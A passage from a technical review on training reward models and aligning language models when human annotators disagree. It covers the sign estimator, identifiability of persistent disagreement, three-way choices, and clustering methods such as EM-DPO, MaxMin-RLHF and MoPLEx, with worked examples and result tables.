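| Bradley–Terry, MultiPref | Majority | 79% | 66% | 0.458 |
| Bradley–Terry, MultiPref | All | 67% | 58% | 0.438 |
| Bradley–Terry, HelpSteer2 | Majority | 75% | 67% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, HelpSteer2 | All | 72% | 63% | 0.489 |
| Regression, HelpSteer2 | Majority | 1.57 points | 0.86 points | 0.488 |
| Regression, HelpSteer2 | All | 0.68 points | 0.34 points | 0.481 |

Keeping every label made the models less confident, but it didn't help them tell divided pairs from agreed ones. None of the AUROC values exceeds 0.5. Those slightly below 0.5 may be due to chance, because a sample of 500 would contain only about 55 strongly divided pairs from MultiPref or 75 from HelpSteer2. Accuracy in predicting individual annotators' choices fell only slightly, from 66.3% with majority labels to 64.8% with all labels on MultiPref, and from 68.3% to 67.8% on HelpSteer2.

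This result qualifies the arithmetic for the 3–2 pair, which assumed that the reward model had seen the pair's votes and could set the two scores freely. On a new pair, the model has to infer from the text how people would vote. If annotators prefer longer answers overall, it may learn to score longer answers higher even on questions where people disagree about length. Although the training labels included the dissent, the model's scores for new answers didn't show where people would disagree.

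Even a perfect single-score model would have trouble with this test, because the best gap between the two answers' scores is zero both when people are evenly split between strong preferences and when everyone finds the answers equally good. Distributional reward models, which predict a spread of scores for each answer, were better at finding pairs that divide people, with AUROC up to 0.65.

### Changing the loss: the sign estimator

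In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) propose a fix that keeps a single reward model and changes only its loss. They aim to rank answers by average utility without recording who made each choice.

Pooled training departs from the simple average of people's tastes because it gives some people more influence than others. Suppose a person's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, such as its length or formality, and each person has their own weights. If the differences in features between answers follow a normal distribution, pooled training recovers a weighted average of people's tastes. Each person's influence is proportional to the average variance of their choices, where a choice made with probability P has variance P(1 − P).

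This gives the least influence to people with the strongest preferences. In the 60–40 example, the variance is about 0.105 for someone who chooses their favourite 88% of the time and 0.018 for someone who chooses it 98% of the time. On this pair alone, the second person would have about a sixth of the first person's influence, though the exact formula averages over many pairs.

The sign estimator looks for scores that put as many of the recorded choices as possible in the right order:

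$$\min_{r}\; -\mathbb{E}\Big[(2Y-1)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x_1)-r(x_2)\big)\Big]$$

Y is 1 if the annotator chose the first answer and 0 otherwise, so each choice that the scores order correctly lowers the loss by one and each mistake raises it by one. The size of the gap between the scores doesn't matter, whereas the ordinary loss penalises a mistake more when the gap is large. The sign function is unsuitable for training a neural network directly because it jumps from −1 to 1, so Aouad and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve of similar shape.

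The method assumes that people's utilities for an answer are spread symmetrically around the average, so that being any given amount above it is as common as being the same amount below it. Aouad and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, most choices on every pair favour the answer with the higher average utility, so scores that agree with the majority on every pair rank the answers correctly. The assumption allows for normally distributed tastes, which economists often use in models of choice.

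The 60–40 example doesn't meet this assumption. The average preference is −0.4, in favour of B. The 60% who prefer A by 2 units are 2.4 above that average, and the 40% who prefer B by 4 are 3.6 below it. Since 53.6% of the choices favour A, the sign estimator ranks A first, as the ordinary loss does. It would also fail on the example that Aouad and colleagues use to introduce the problem, in which 70% of people slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other.

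With a single pair, both losses follow the majority of choices, so the sign estimator can help only when the scores have to fit many pairs at once. In the three-answer example, it ranks A first, B second and C third, which matches their order by average utility. This works even though the utilities aren't symmetric, because the majority happens to favour the answer with the higher average utility in every pair.

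Aouad and colleagues tested the method on a simulated population of 200 "digital twins", which are profiles built from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. They gave each profile to GPT-4o-mini, which estimated how likely that person would be to prefer each answer in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used these probabilities to calculate a set of taste weights for each twin, and treated the average of the 200 sets as the population's true preferences.

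They then drew individual choices from the simulated population and trained reward models on them. The reward model's ranking differed from the population's average preference on 12% of pairs with ordinary training and 8% with the sign estimator. The sign estimator also reduced the angle between the estimated and true taste weights from 63° to 41°, where 0° means they point in the same direction. It did better than a clustering method that used information about who made each choice.

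The simulated population didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method can tolerate some departure from it. However, the twins disagreed only mildly. Two twins' chances of preferring an answer differed by 10 percentage points on average. When Aouad and colleagues increased the differences, the sign estimator's advantage grew. Both the preferences and the correct answers came from models, so the experiment doesn't show how large the improvement would be with real annotators.

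The sign estimator's average ranking is more accurate, but its scores lose information about how much people disagree. Under the ordinary loss, the gap between two answers' scores estimates, perhaps poorly, how many people would choose each one. The sign estimator recovers only the order, so a pair that divides people 51 to 49 can end up with the same gap as one that divides them 99 to 1.

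## Can comparison data show whether a disagreement is noise?

A count of how many people chose each answer doesn't show why they disagreed. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out which explanations such a count leaves open and what else developers would have to record to choose between them. The paper, from a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, consists mainly of proofs, and its experiments use only simulated annotators.

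### Three quantities behind a split

Saravanan and colleagues analyse one pair of answers, A and B, at a time. They assume that on any occasion a person prefers A, prefers B, or prefers neither. "Neither" covers ties, refusals to judge, and answers the person cannot compare. A person's reaction may change between occasions, but each person has fixed probabilities for the three reactions.

Let m be the probability that a person prefers A minus the probability that the same person prefers B. Someone who always prefers A has an m of 1, and someone who always prefers B has an m of −1. An m of 0 fits both a person who leans each way equally often and a person who never has a preference. The paper describes a population by three quantities:

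- μ is the average direction of preference, which is the mean of m across people.
- τ is persistent disagreement, which is the variance of m across people. It is 0 when everyone has the same m, and reaches its maximum of 1 when half of people always prefer A and half always prefer B.
- α is the share of reactions that favour neither answer.

τ compares people's tendencies rather than their individual choices, so it excludes within-person inconsistency. If each person chooses A 60% of the time, the recorded choices vary but τ is 0.

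Many annotation tools make people choose A or B even when they prefer neither. The paper assumes that people in this position pick at random, with equal chances. The share of choices that go to A is then

$$P(A) = \frac{1+\mu}{2}$$

A 60% share therefore means μ is 0.2. Neither τ nor α appears in the formula, so developers can't work them out from anonymous forced choices, however many they collect.

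### Three explanations for an even split

When exactly half of the choices go to A, μ is 0. Three very different populations would produce this result.

| Population | τ | α | Forced choices for A | One person's two answers differ | People choose "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans to A or B at random on each occasion | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
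| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Developers would want to respond differently to each population. They could reasonably treat the variation in the first as noise. For the second, a model would need information about which camp a user belongs to. For the third, either answer might be acceptable, or the question might need rewording.

But anonymous forced choices look the same in all three cases, so any procedure that uses only these choices, however many, will reach any given conclusion equally often in each case. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a test for telling two such populations apart must be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

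Uneven splits leave the same questions open, within limits. The paper proves that a given μ is compatible with every combination of τ and α that satisfies

$$0 \le \alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

For a 60–40 split, α could be anything from 0 to 0.8. At 0.8, 20% of people prefer A and the other 80% have no preference, but half of that 80% pick A by chance. If α is 0, τ could be anything from 0 to 0.96. At 0.96, 60% always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. Both ranges are narrower when the vote is more lopsided. At 95–5, α can't exceed 0.1 and τ can't exceed 0.19.

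### Asking the same question again

Developers can measure τ by asking the same person to compare the same pair twice. Each choice, Y, is scored as 1 for A and −1 for B. The product of the two choices is then 1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so the probability that they differ is (1 − the average product)/2.

For two people picked at random, the choices are independent and each averages μ, so the average product is μ². For one person asked twice, the average product is m². Across the whole population this comes to μ² + τ, because the variance of m is the mean of m² minus μ². The two rates of disagreement are therefore

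$$D_{\text{different}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}$$

and subtracting one from the other leaves

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Suppose two people disagree about a pair 50% of the time, while one person asked twice gives different answers 15% of the time. The gap is 0.35, so τ is 0.70 out of a maximum of 1. If people contradicted themselves as often as they contradicted one another, τ would be 0. This happens with the four annotators described earlier who share the same tastes but pick their favourite only 80% of the time. Both their rates are 32%, so the test correctly shows no persistent disagreement.

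The test assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first. Someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes τ look larger than it is. If memory had halved the rate of self-contradiction in this example from 30% to 15%, the true τ would be 0.40, not 0.70. A long gap between the two questions reduces this problem but gives people time to change their minds, which the test would count as inconsistency.

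Measuring τ for a single pair also takes many repeats. With 100 people each answering twice, the estimate of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about ±0.14, even if developers knew the exact rate of disagreement between people. Real datasets have only a few annotators per pair. Developers could instead average both rates over many pairs, because the formula also holds for averages. They would learn how much persistent disagreement the dataset contains, but not which pairs it affects.

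### Letting people abstain

Even an accurate τ of 0.70 doesn't explain why people contradict themselves 15% of the time. There may be two equal camps whose members pick their favourite about 92% of the time. Or 35% of people may always prefer A, 35% may always prefer B, and 30% may have no preference and pick at random. Both populations produce rates of 50% and 15%, so α could be anywhere from 0 to 0.30.

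Letting people abstain would settle this. The share who abstain is α, and the share who choose A minus the share who choose B is μ. If 30% abstained in the example, the second explanation would have to be right. If nobody abstained, the self-contradictions would come from people who had a preference each time, but not always the same one.

But abstentions can't replace repeats. If 30% abstain and the rest divide equally between A and B, τ could still be anything from 0 to 0.70. Saravanan and colleagues prove that developers need both abstentions and repeats to determine all three quantities. They also show that a single abstain button can't separate people who find the answers equally good from people who can't compare them, so each group would need its own button.

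An abstain option also guards against wrongly assuming that people without a preference pick at random when forced to choose. Suppose 20% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, while the other 40% have no preference but always pick A because it is longer. A then wins 60% of the choices, although twice as many people prefer B. Those who pick A for its length would pick it again if asked twice, so the repeat test would wrongly count them as having a firm preference. However, real annotators might abstain just to save effort, whereas the model treats every abstention as a lack of preference.

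The paper's simulations compared three kinds of pair: high τ, high α, and both low. A simple rule used estimates of τ and α to decide whether to personalise the response, ask for more information, or treat the disagreement as noise. With anonymous choices alone, the rule did little better than guessing. Adding repeats allowed it to identify the pairs with high τ, and adding abstentions the pairs with high α, but it identified all three kinds reliably only with both. Because the simulated annotators followed the model's assumptions, these results check the proofs but don't test how well the assumptions fit real people.

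A high τ does not prove that people's values differ either, because Saravanan and colleagues also count it as persistent disagreement when annotators consistently read the instructions differently from one another.

### Hidden groups and three-way choices

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that when each person makes only one choice between two answers, looking at many pairs together doesn't reveal camps that a single pair conceals.

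Like Aouad and colleagues, they assume that a person's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose half of the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights. If the first half's reward for A is higher than its reward for B by t, the second half's is lower by t. The overall chance of choosing A is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(-t) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

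This holds for every pair of answers. The data would look the same if nobody cared about any feature, or if the camps disagreed about formality instead of length, so a clustering method could not find the right groups.

The proof depends on only one choice from each person. With two choices from the same person, these camps would show up, because someone who chose the longer answer once would usually do so again. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that developers can recover one person's weights from enough varied comparisons. But the number needed grows with the number of features, which would be very large for a realistic reward model.

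Their preferred solution is to let people choose the best of three answers. For example, the answers could be short, medium and long, with half of people strongly favouring length and half brevity. Each step up in length raises the reward by 3 units for the first group and lowers it by 3 for the second. Every two-way comparison then splits 50–50, as it would if everyone chose at random. In a three-way choice, the short and long answers get about 48% each and the medium one about 5%, whereas random choice would give each a third.

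Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012 for a choice model used in economics. The theorem states that one three-way choice from each of an unlimited number of people is enough to recover the whole distribution of feature weights. It assumes that the answers' features vary in every direction, that people's tastes are unrelated to which answers they see, and that the distribution of weights doesn't have extremely heavy tails.

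*Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about rewards. It compares two populations that rank answers A, B and C. In the first, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the second, half of people rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every two-way comparison splits 50–50 in both populations, but a third of the first population ranks B first, while nobody in the second does.

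Three-way choices help because each one combines two judgements from the same person. Someone who picks A from A, B and C prefers it to both B and C, whereas separate two-way comparisons don't show whether the same people hold both preferences. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that this is exactly the information needed to calculate how much an answer's rank varies across people.

They also show that for any size of choice set, there are two different populations that agree on every choice up to that size and differ only on larger ones, so three-way choices are not always enough. The theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues use avoids this limit because it assumes a particular formula for rewards and choices. Even two-way comparisons can be enough under stronger assumptions, such as the extension of the Bradley–Terry model to full rankings, but those assumptions then provide information that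 is missing from the data.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated users with three personality types, two of which had exactly opposite tastes. Each user made one choice, and the clustering method EM-DPO had to infer the types. When trained on three-way choices, it ordered answers correctly 58.4% of the time for each of the opposed types, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% for two-way choices. For the third type, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models that were given the true types in training reached 76.0% and 77.3% for the opposed types, so EM-DPO still missed most of the possible improvement. Each three-way choice also contains more information than a two-way one, which may account for part of the gain.

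### How far apart people's rewards are

τ measures persistent disagreement by how differently people choose, not by how strongly they feel. Once people choose B almost every time, an even stronger preference for B barely changes τ.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, try to measure differences in reward directly. They want to train a single policy that maximises people's average reward, which ordinary DPO doesn't do when people disagree. Let d be the average difference between people's rewards for A and B, and let V be the variance of that difference across people. They approximate the share of people who choose A as

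$$P(A) \approx \sigma(d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(d)\,V$$

where σ″ is the curvature of the logistic function. DPO in effect uses only the first term. In the earlier example where 60% of people prefer A by 2 units and 40% prefer B by 4, d is −0.4, so the first term predicts that 40% of choices will go to A. V is 8.64, and including it raises the prediction to 61%. The true figure is 53.6%. The correction overshoots, but it does explain how most choices can favour A when the average reward favours B.

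Developers can't estimate V from anonymous choices. Shirali and colleagues prove this for any M-estimator, a method that fits a model by minimising an average loss over the data, as most preference learning does. In the example, V would be 0 if everyone shared the same slight preference for A, but the choices would still split 53.6% in favour of A.

Knowing that two choices came from the same person is enough to make progress, even if they concern different prompts. Shirali and colleagues train a model on such linked choices to predict how likely one person is to make both. They then apply it to the same pair twice. If J₁ is the predicted chance that someone chooses A both times and J₂ is the chance of choosing A and then B, they estimate the variance as

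$$V \approx \frac{J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(d)^2}$$

The numerator is the variance across people in the chance of choosing A, which is a quarter of τ. So this is the repeat test with a model's prediction in place of a real second answer. People can't be swayed by remembering their first answer, but the prediction has to be accurate for a situation that may never occur in the training data.

The denominator is the squared slope of the logistic function, which converts differences in choice into differences in reward. This works well only for mild preferences. If two equal groups prefer opposite answers by 1 unit of reward, the formula gives a variance of 0.85, close to the true value of 1. If they prefer them by 4 units, it gives 3.7, while the true variance is 16.

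Shirali and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated population with three equal groups, whose favourite answers lay at −10, 0 and 10 on a scale. Answers near −10 and 10 had the highest average reward, but ordinary DPO favoured those near 0. The corrected version favoured the answers near −10 and 10.

Shirali and colleagues also consider the case where developers have a choice from every type of person on every pair. A modified DPO loss can then learn the average reward correctly, using only the pairs on which all types agree. This works because unanimous choices still reflect strength of preference. If one type prefers A by 2 units and another prefers B by 4, they will both choose A 1.6% of the time and both choose B 11.7% of the time, so the unanimous choices favour B, as the average reward does. They prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that finds the right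 policy has to ignore the pairs on which types disagree. A method can therefore discard split votes without assuming that anyone made a mistake, although it wastes a lot of data. As a more practical alternative, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results.

### What datasets would need to record

The most basic requirement is an identifier that links each annotator's choices without revealing who the annotator is. Without one, developers can't compare how often people agree with themselves to how often they agree with others, or use the method of Shirali and colleagues. If privacy rules out identifiers, choices among three options can still show some groups with opposed preferences.

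Saravanan and colleagues propose repeating questions for only a small part of the dataset. MultiPref contains about 40,000 judgements, so asking annotators to judge 1,000 of the pairs a second time would add 2.5%. If the repeats came from many different annotators, they would measure the average rate of self-contradiction to within about 3 percentage points. The repeats should come days or weeks later, so that annotators are less likely to remember their original answers.

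Annotators also need a way to say that they prefer neither answer, ideally with separate options for "equally good" and "can't compare". MultiPref let annotators choose a tie, but it didn't have them repeat comparisons, so we can't tell whether those who chose an answer would choose it again. To separate differences in values from different readings of the instructions, developers would also have to ask annotators for their reasons, as researchers have done in natural language inference.

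## How do clustering methods work, and do they force people into groups?

If a dataset records which choices came from the same person, clustering methods can look for groups of people who tend to choose alike. They search the choices themselves, so developers don't have to decide in advance whether nationality, age or a taste for short answers divides people.

### Expectation-maximisation

Developers have to estimate both who belongs to each cluster and what each cluster prefers, and each estimate depends on the other. Expectation-maximisation (EM) handles this by starting with a guess and improving the two estimates in turn. Dawid and Skene used the same idea to estimate true labels and raters' error rates together.

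EM-DPO, the method that Chidambaram and colleagues tested on three-way choices, works as follows:

1. Choose the number of clusters, K, and make one copy of the language model for each. The copies need different starting points, because identical copies would fit everyone equally well and never separate. A simpler clustering method can supply the first guess.
2. Calculate the probability that each person belongs to each cluster, given all of that person's choices.
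3. Retrain every cluster's model on everyone's choices, weighting each choice by the probability that the person who made it belongs to that cluster. Set each cluster's estimated size to the average of its membership probabilities.
4. Recalculate the probabilities with the new models and retrain again, until little changes.

The probability that a person belongs to cluster k is

$$\gamma_k = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(c_j)}{\sum_{l} \eta_l \prod_j P_l(c_j)}$$

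where η_k is the cluster's estimated share of the population and P_k(c_j) is the probability that its model gives to the person's j-th choice.

Suppose there are two clusters of equal size. Cluster 1's model gives each of a person's choices a probability of 0.7, and cluster 2's model gives each of them 0.4. After one choice, the probability that the person belongs to cluster 1 is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4), or 0.64. After four choices it is 0.7⁴/(0.7⁴ + 0.4⁴), or 0.90. In the next round of training, each of the four choices counts as 0.90 of a choice for cluster 1's model and 0.10 for cluster 2's.

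Some methods use hard assignment instead, which places each person entirely in the best-fitting cluster. After a single choice, hard assignment would put all of this person's data in cluster 1, despite a 36% chance that the person belongs to cluster 2.

### Serving the worst-off cluster

Once developers have a model for each cluster, they can give every user the model for that user's cluster, or they can train one policy that tries to serve all the clusters. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take the second route. They fit a reward model to each cluster by hard assignment and then train a single policy with the objective

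$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{k}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r_k(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the cluster with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that cluster's reward. The rule comes from egalitarian theories of social choice, in which the measure of a society is how its worst-off members fare.

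Chakraborty and colleagues first measured how poorly a single reward model can predict a minority's preferences. They used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When the second group was outnumbered two to one, accuracy for that group fell to 49%, and at ten to one it fell to 42%, which is worse than chance. Accuracy for the majority stayed at about 72%.

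They then mixed 60 simulated annotators from two groups in equal numbers and set the number of clusters to two. After four rounds, the algorithm had assigned every annotator to the correct group. On one of three such datasets, the resulting policy beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60% for the other, with GPT-4 as the judge. A policy trained with a single reward model, on data split ten to one between the groups, won 55% for the majority and 45% for the minority.

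That comparison favours MaxMin-RLHF, because its clusters came from balanced data. A single reward model trained on equal amounts of data from each group led to win rates of 56% and 52%. With only 50 test prompts, the remaining gap could be due to chance.

In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. But these two preferences are compatible, so the experiment doesn't show how the method handles groups whose preferences conflict. *MPO* (2025) proposes an alternative that needs less computation. It says that balancing competing objectives can make MaxMin-RLHF's training unstable, and that training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning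 takes a lot of computation.

### Reward and regret

The max-min rule compares one cluster's reward with another's, but preference pairs don't contain enough information to make that comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only differences between scores affect choices. Adding 5 to every score in a cluster's reward model changes none of its predictions, but it can change which cluster looks worst off.

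Suppose a policy has to choose between answers X and Y.

| Answer | Cluster 1's reward | Cluster 2's reward | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Y | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The max-min rule picks X, because X's lowest reward is 3 and Y's is 2. If training had happened to set a lower zero point for cluster 2, raising both of its rewards by 5, they would be 8 for X and 7 for Y. The lowest rewards would then be 6 for X and 7 for Y, and the rule would pick Y, although nobody's preferences had changed. Developers therefore have to fix the zero point of each reward model in some other way before they apply the rule.

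Chidambaram and colleagues use regret instead, which avoids this problem. A cluster's regret is the expected reward it would get from its own best policy minus the reward it gets from the shared one:

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}\left[r_k(x,y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_k(x,y)\right]$$

Cluster 1 scores answer X four units below its favourite, while cluster 2 scores answer Y only one unit below its favourite, so choosing Y minimises the largest regret. Adding a constant to all of a cluster's scores doesn't change its regret, because the scores of its favourite and the chosen answer rise equally.

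Comparing regret across clusters still assumes that a unit of reward means the same in each one. If a cluster's members choose less consistently, the Bradley–Terry model gives them smaller gaps between scores, which makes their regrets smaller too. The shared policy may then give that cluster less weight, even if its members care just as much about the outcome.

EM-DPO produces only the clusters and a policy for each one. A separate algorithm, MinMax Regret Aggregation, then trains the shared policy. It starts by giving each cluster equal weight and training a policy with DPO for a few batches. It then measures each cluster's regret, increases the weight of the clusters with the most regret, and trains again.

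Chidambaram and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated annotators who answered opinion polls as people in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan had done. The training set had 1,500 annotators, with 32 questions each. EM-DPO wasn't given the annotators' countries. The table shows how often each method ordered two answers correctly. For methods that trained several policies, each country's figure comes from the policy that suited that country best.

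| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO policy for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| A DPO policy for each country, with countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

Clustering helped Britain, the smallest group, but slightly reduced accuracy for Indonesia and Mexico. Even with the correct countries, average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, so any clustering method had little to gain. The shared policy did better by its own measure, with a largest regret for any cluster of 1.73, compared with 3.18 for the single DPO policy and 3.54 for a simple average of the cluster policies.

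### Clustering rankings instead of people

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, use EM to sort rankings of several answers into clusters. They rely on the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best answer, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_m) = \prod_{t=1}^{m-1} \frac{e^{r(y_t)}}{\sum_{l=t}^{m} e^{r(y_l)}}$$

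If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the annotator has a 67% chance of putting the highest-scoring answer first, and then a 73% chance of putting the middle one ahead of the lowest. The whole ranking therefore has a probability of 49%.

Short rankings can't always reveal the right clusters, for reasons similar to those that limit preference pairs. Li and colleagues adapt an earlier proof that k clusters can be impossible to identify when each ranking contains 2k − 1 answers or fewer. With four clusters, each ranking would therefore need at least eight answers, which few annotators would want to produce.

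To lengthen the rankings, MoPLEx generates extra answers with the original language model and places them all below the ones that annotators ranked. Li and colleagues checked this with reward models trained on each criterion in their data, which scored more than 81% of the generated answers below the existing ones. No annotator judged the extra answers, so placing them last adds an assumption about people's preferences rather than new evidence.

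Li and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. UltraFeedback contains rankings of four answers by helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they follow instructions, and the task was to identify the criterion behind each ranking. Persona contains preference pairs from 12 user profiles that differ in age, sex and race. Clustering accuracy is the share of rankings a method placed in the right cluster, and ranking accuracy is the share of answer pairs it ordered correctly.

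| Method | Clustering accuracy, UltraFeedback | Clustering accuracy, Persona | Ranking accuracy, UltraFeedback | Ranking accuracy, Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO policy | none | none | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2% | 18.4% | 60.6% | 49.8% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 18.3% | 59.3% | 49.6% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% | 75.0% | 76.4% |

With four clusters, random placement would be right about 25% of the time, so MaxMin-RLHF and EM-DPO learned almost nothing about the groups in UltraFeedback. On Persona, they predicted preferences less accurately than a single policy trained on everyone. So poor clusters can be worse than none, because each model learns from less data while the people in its cluster are no more alike than the whole group.

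However, the test treated each ranking as a separate item. MaxMin-RLHF and EM-DPO are designed to combine many choices from one person, as in the example where four choices raised a membership probability from 0.64 to 0.90. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well these methods would work on data that links each person's choices.

The extra answers also explain only part of MoPLEx's success. Without them, its ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback fell from 75.0% to 70.7%. Using one cluster instead of four reduced accuracy further, to 65.5%. In theory, rankings of four answers are too short to guarantee that four clusters can be found. But the proof allows each answer to have any score, whereas a language model learns patterns that carry over from one prompt to the next, which may be why MoPLEx did better than the proof suggests.

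MoPLEx clusters rankings rather than people, so two rankings by the same person can end up in different clusters. This suits an annotator who agrees with one group about tone and the other about length. But the method ignores which rankings came from the same person, and that information is among the best evidence of persistent disagreement.

### What a membership probability means

EM-DPO assumes that everyone belongs to exactly one cluster, so it still forces people into discrete groups even though EM gives each person a probability for each cluster. If someone has a 64% probability for one cluster and 36% for another, those numbers express uncertainty about which cluster the person belongs to. That uncertainty disappears as the person makes more choices, even if their preferences really are mixed.

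An annotator might agree with cluster 1 on tone and with cluster 2 on length. On questions about tone, cluster 1's model gives each of the annotator's choices a probability of 0.7, and cluster 2's gives each 0.4. On questions about length, these figures are reversed. If 11 of 20 questions are about tone, the probability that the annotator belongs to cluster 1 is 75%. If 55 of 100 questions are about tone, it is 99.6%. The mix of questions is the same, but the extra data makes the assignment to cluster 1 nearly certain. Cluster 1's model will then be fitted to the annotator's choices about length as well, and these will count as departures from its reward scale.

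Probabilistic membership matters most when people have made few choices. It stops the algorithm from assigning people to a single cluster too early, and Chidambaram and colleagues argue that it has better theoretical guarantees than hard assignment. With plenty of data, both approaches assign almost every person to just one cluster.

Training produces K separate policies in any case, so a system that gives each user the best-fitting one offers only K kinds of behaviour. A system could blend the policies according to each user's membership probabilities, but for the annotator with 100 choices the blend would be almost entirely cluster 1's policy. Personalised methods such as PAL avoid this by describing each person as a mixture of prototypes.

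If a new user hasn't made any choices, the only available membership probabilities are the relative sizes of the clusters. Chidambaram and colleagues intend their shared policy for this case. It avoids forcing the user into a group but doesn't adapt to them.

### How many clusters are there?

With every method described so far, developers must choose the number of clusters, and the data often supports more than one choice. *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four options, using only the share of people who prefer one option over the other in each pair. Option 1 beats every other option with 90% support, options 2 and 3 each beat option 4 with 90% support, and people are evenly split between options 2 and 3.

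| Number of groups | Size and ranking of each group | Average pairs, out of six, on which people agree with their group's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100%: 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5.0 |
| Two | 90%: 1, 2, 3, 4; 10%: 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5.4 |
| Three | 50%: 1, 2, 3, 4; 40%: 1, 3, 2, 4; 10%: 4, 3, 2, 1 | 6.0 |

With two groups, the larger one still contains people who disagree about options 2 and 3, and its single ranking treats the minority among them as exceptions. With three groups, the two sides of that disagreement fall into separate groups. The same population can therefore support either of Pan and colleagues' criticisms, depending on how many groups the analyst allows.

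Aledo and colleagues prove that allowing another group never makes the fit worse. Developers therefore can't choose the number of groups by fit to the training data alone, since this would favour splitting people further until the fit could no longer improve. To avoid this, they usually test each number of groups on choices left out of the training data.

Chidambaram and colleagues did this for EM-DPO and chose four clusters for both of their datasets. One dataset contained opinion polls from four countries, but the other contained only three simulated personality types. Accuracy showed no clear trend as the number of clusters changed, so they relied on reward margins, which measure how strongly a policy favours the preferred answer. Their test also needed extensive data from a small but varied set of users, which developers may not have.

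Li and colleagues gave MoPLEx the correct number of criteria for UltraFeedback and the correct number of profiles for Persona. On Persona, using more than 12 clusters brought no significant improvement. They list the fixed number of clusters as a limitation, because a system that keeps collecting feedback might need to add more. With EM-DPO, memory use grows in proportion to the number of clusters and training time grows at least as fast, so developers may also use four clusters because they lack the computing resources for eight.

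### People who fit no cluster

Membership probabilities have to add up to 1, so EM can't represent a person who belongs to no cluster. Suppose cluster 1's model gives each of someone's choices a probability of 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, and cluster 2's model gives each of them 0.4. After 20 choices, the person's probability of belonging to cluster 1 is 99%, because EM only compares the clusters with each other.

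Developers could find people who fit no cluster well by looking at the probabilities that each person's best cluster gives to their choices, before EM rescales them. Low probabilities could mean that the person has unusual but consistent tastes or is choosing carelessly, and developers would need to ask some questions twice to find out which.

People with unusual tastes also affect the cluster they are assigned to. Their choices pull its model slightly away from the other members' preferences, but if there are few such people, the model will mostly fit the other members. A new cluster would represent them better, but it would have very little data.

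### Disagreement inside a cluster, and the case for accepting it

A cluster's model treats disagreement among its members the same way a pooled model treats disagreement among everyone. In the opinion polls, 84% of Mexicans supported using the army against drug traffickers and 13% opposed it. A model that captured the Mexican answers perfectly would still treat the 13% as random variation. The simulation also treated them this way, because it drew each Mexican annotator's answer at random from the national figures. Real people who oppose using the army would probably give the same answer if asked again, and might agree with one another on related questions.

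In *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) defend clustering as a compromise between two kinds of error. A model fitted to one person has high variance, because its estimates depend heavily on the few choices that person made. A model fitted to everyone has low variance but high bias, because it scores responses the same way for people with different tastes. A model fitted to a cluster has less variance than the first and less bias than the second.

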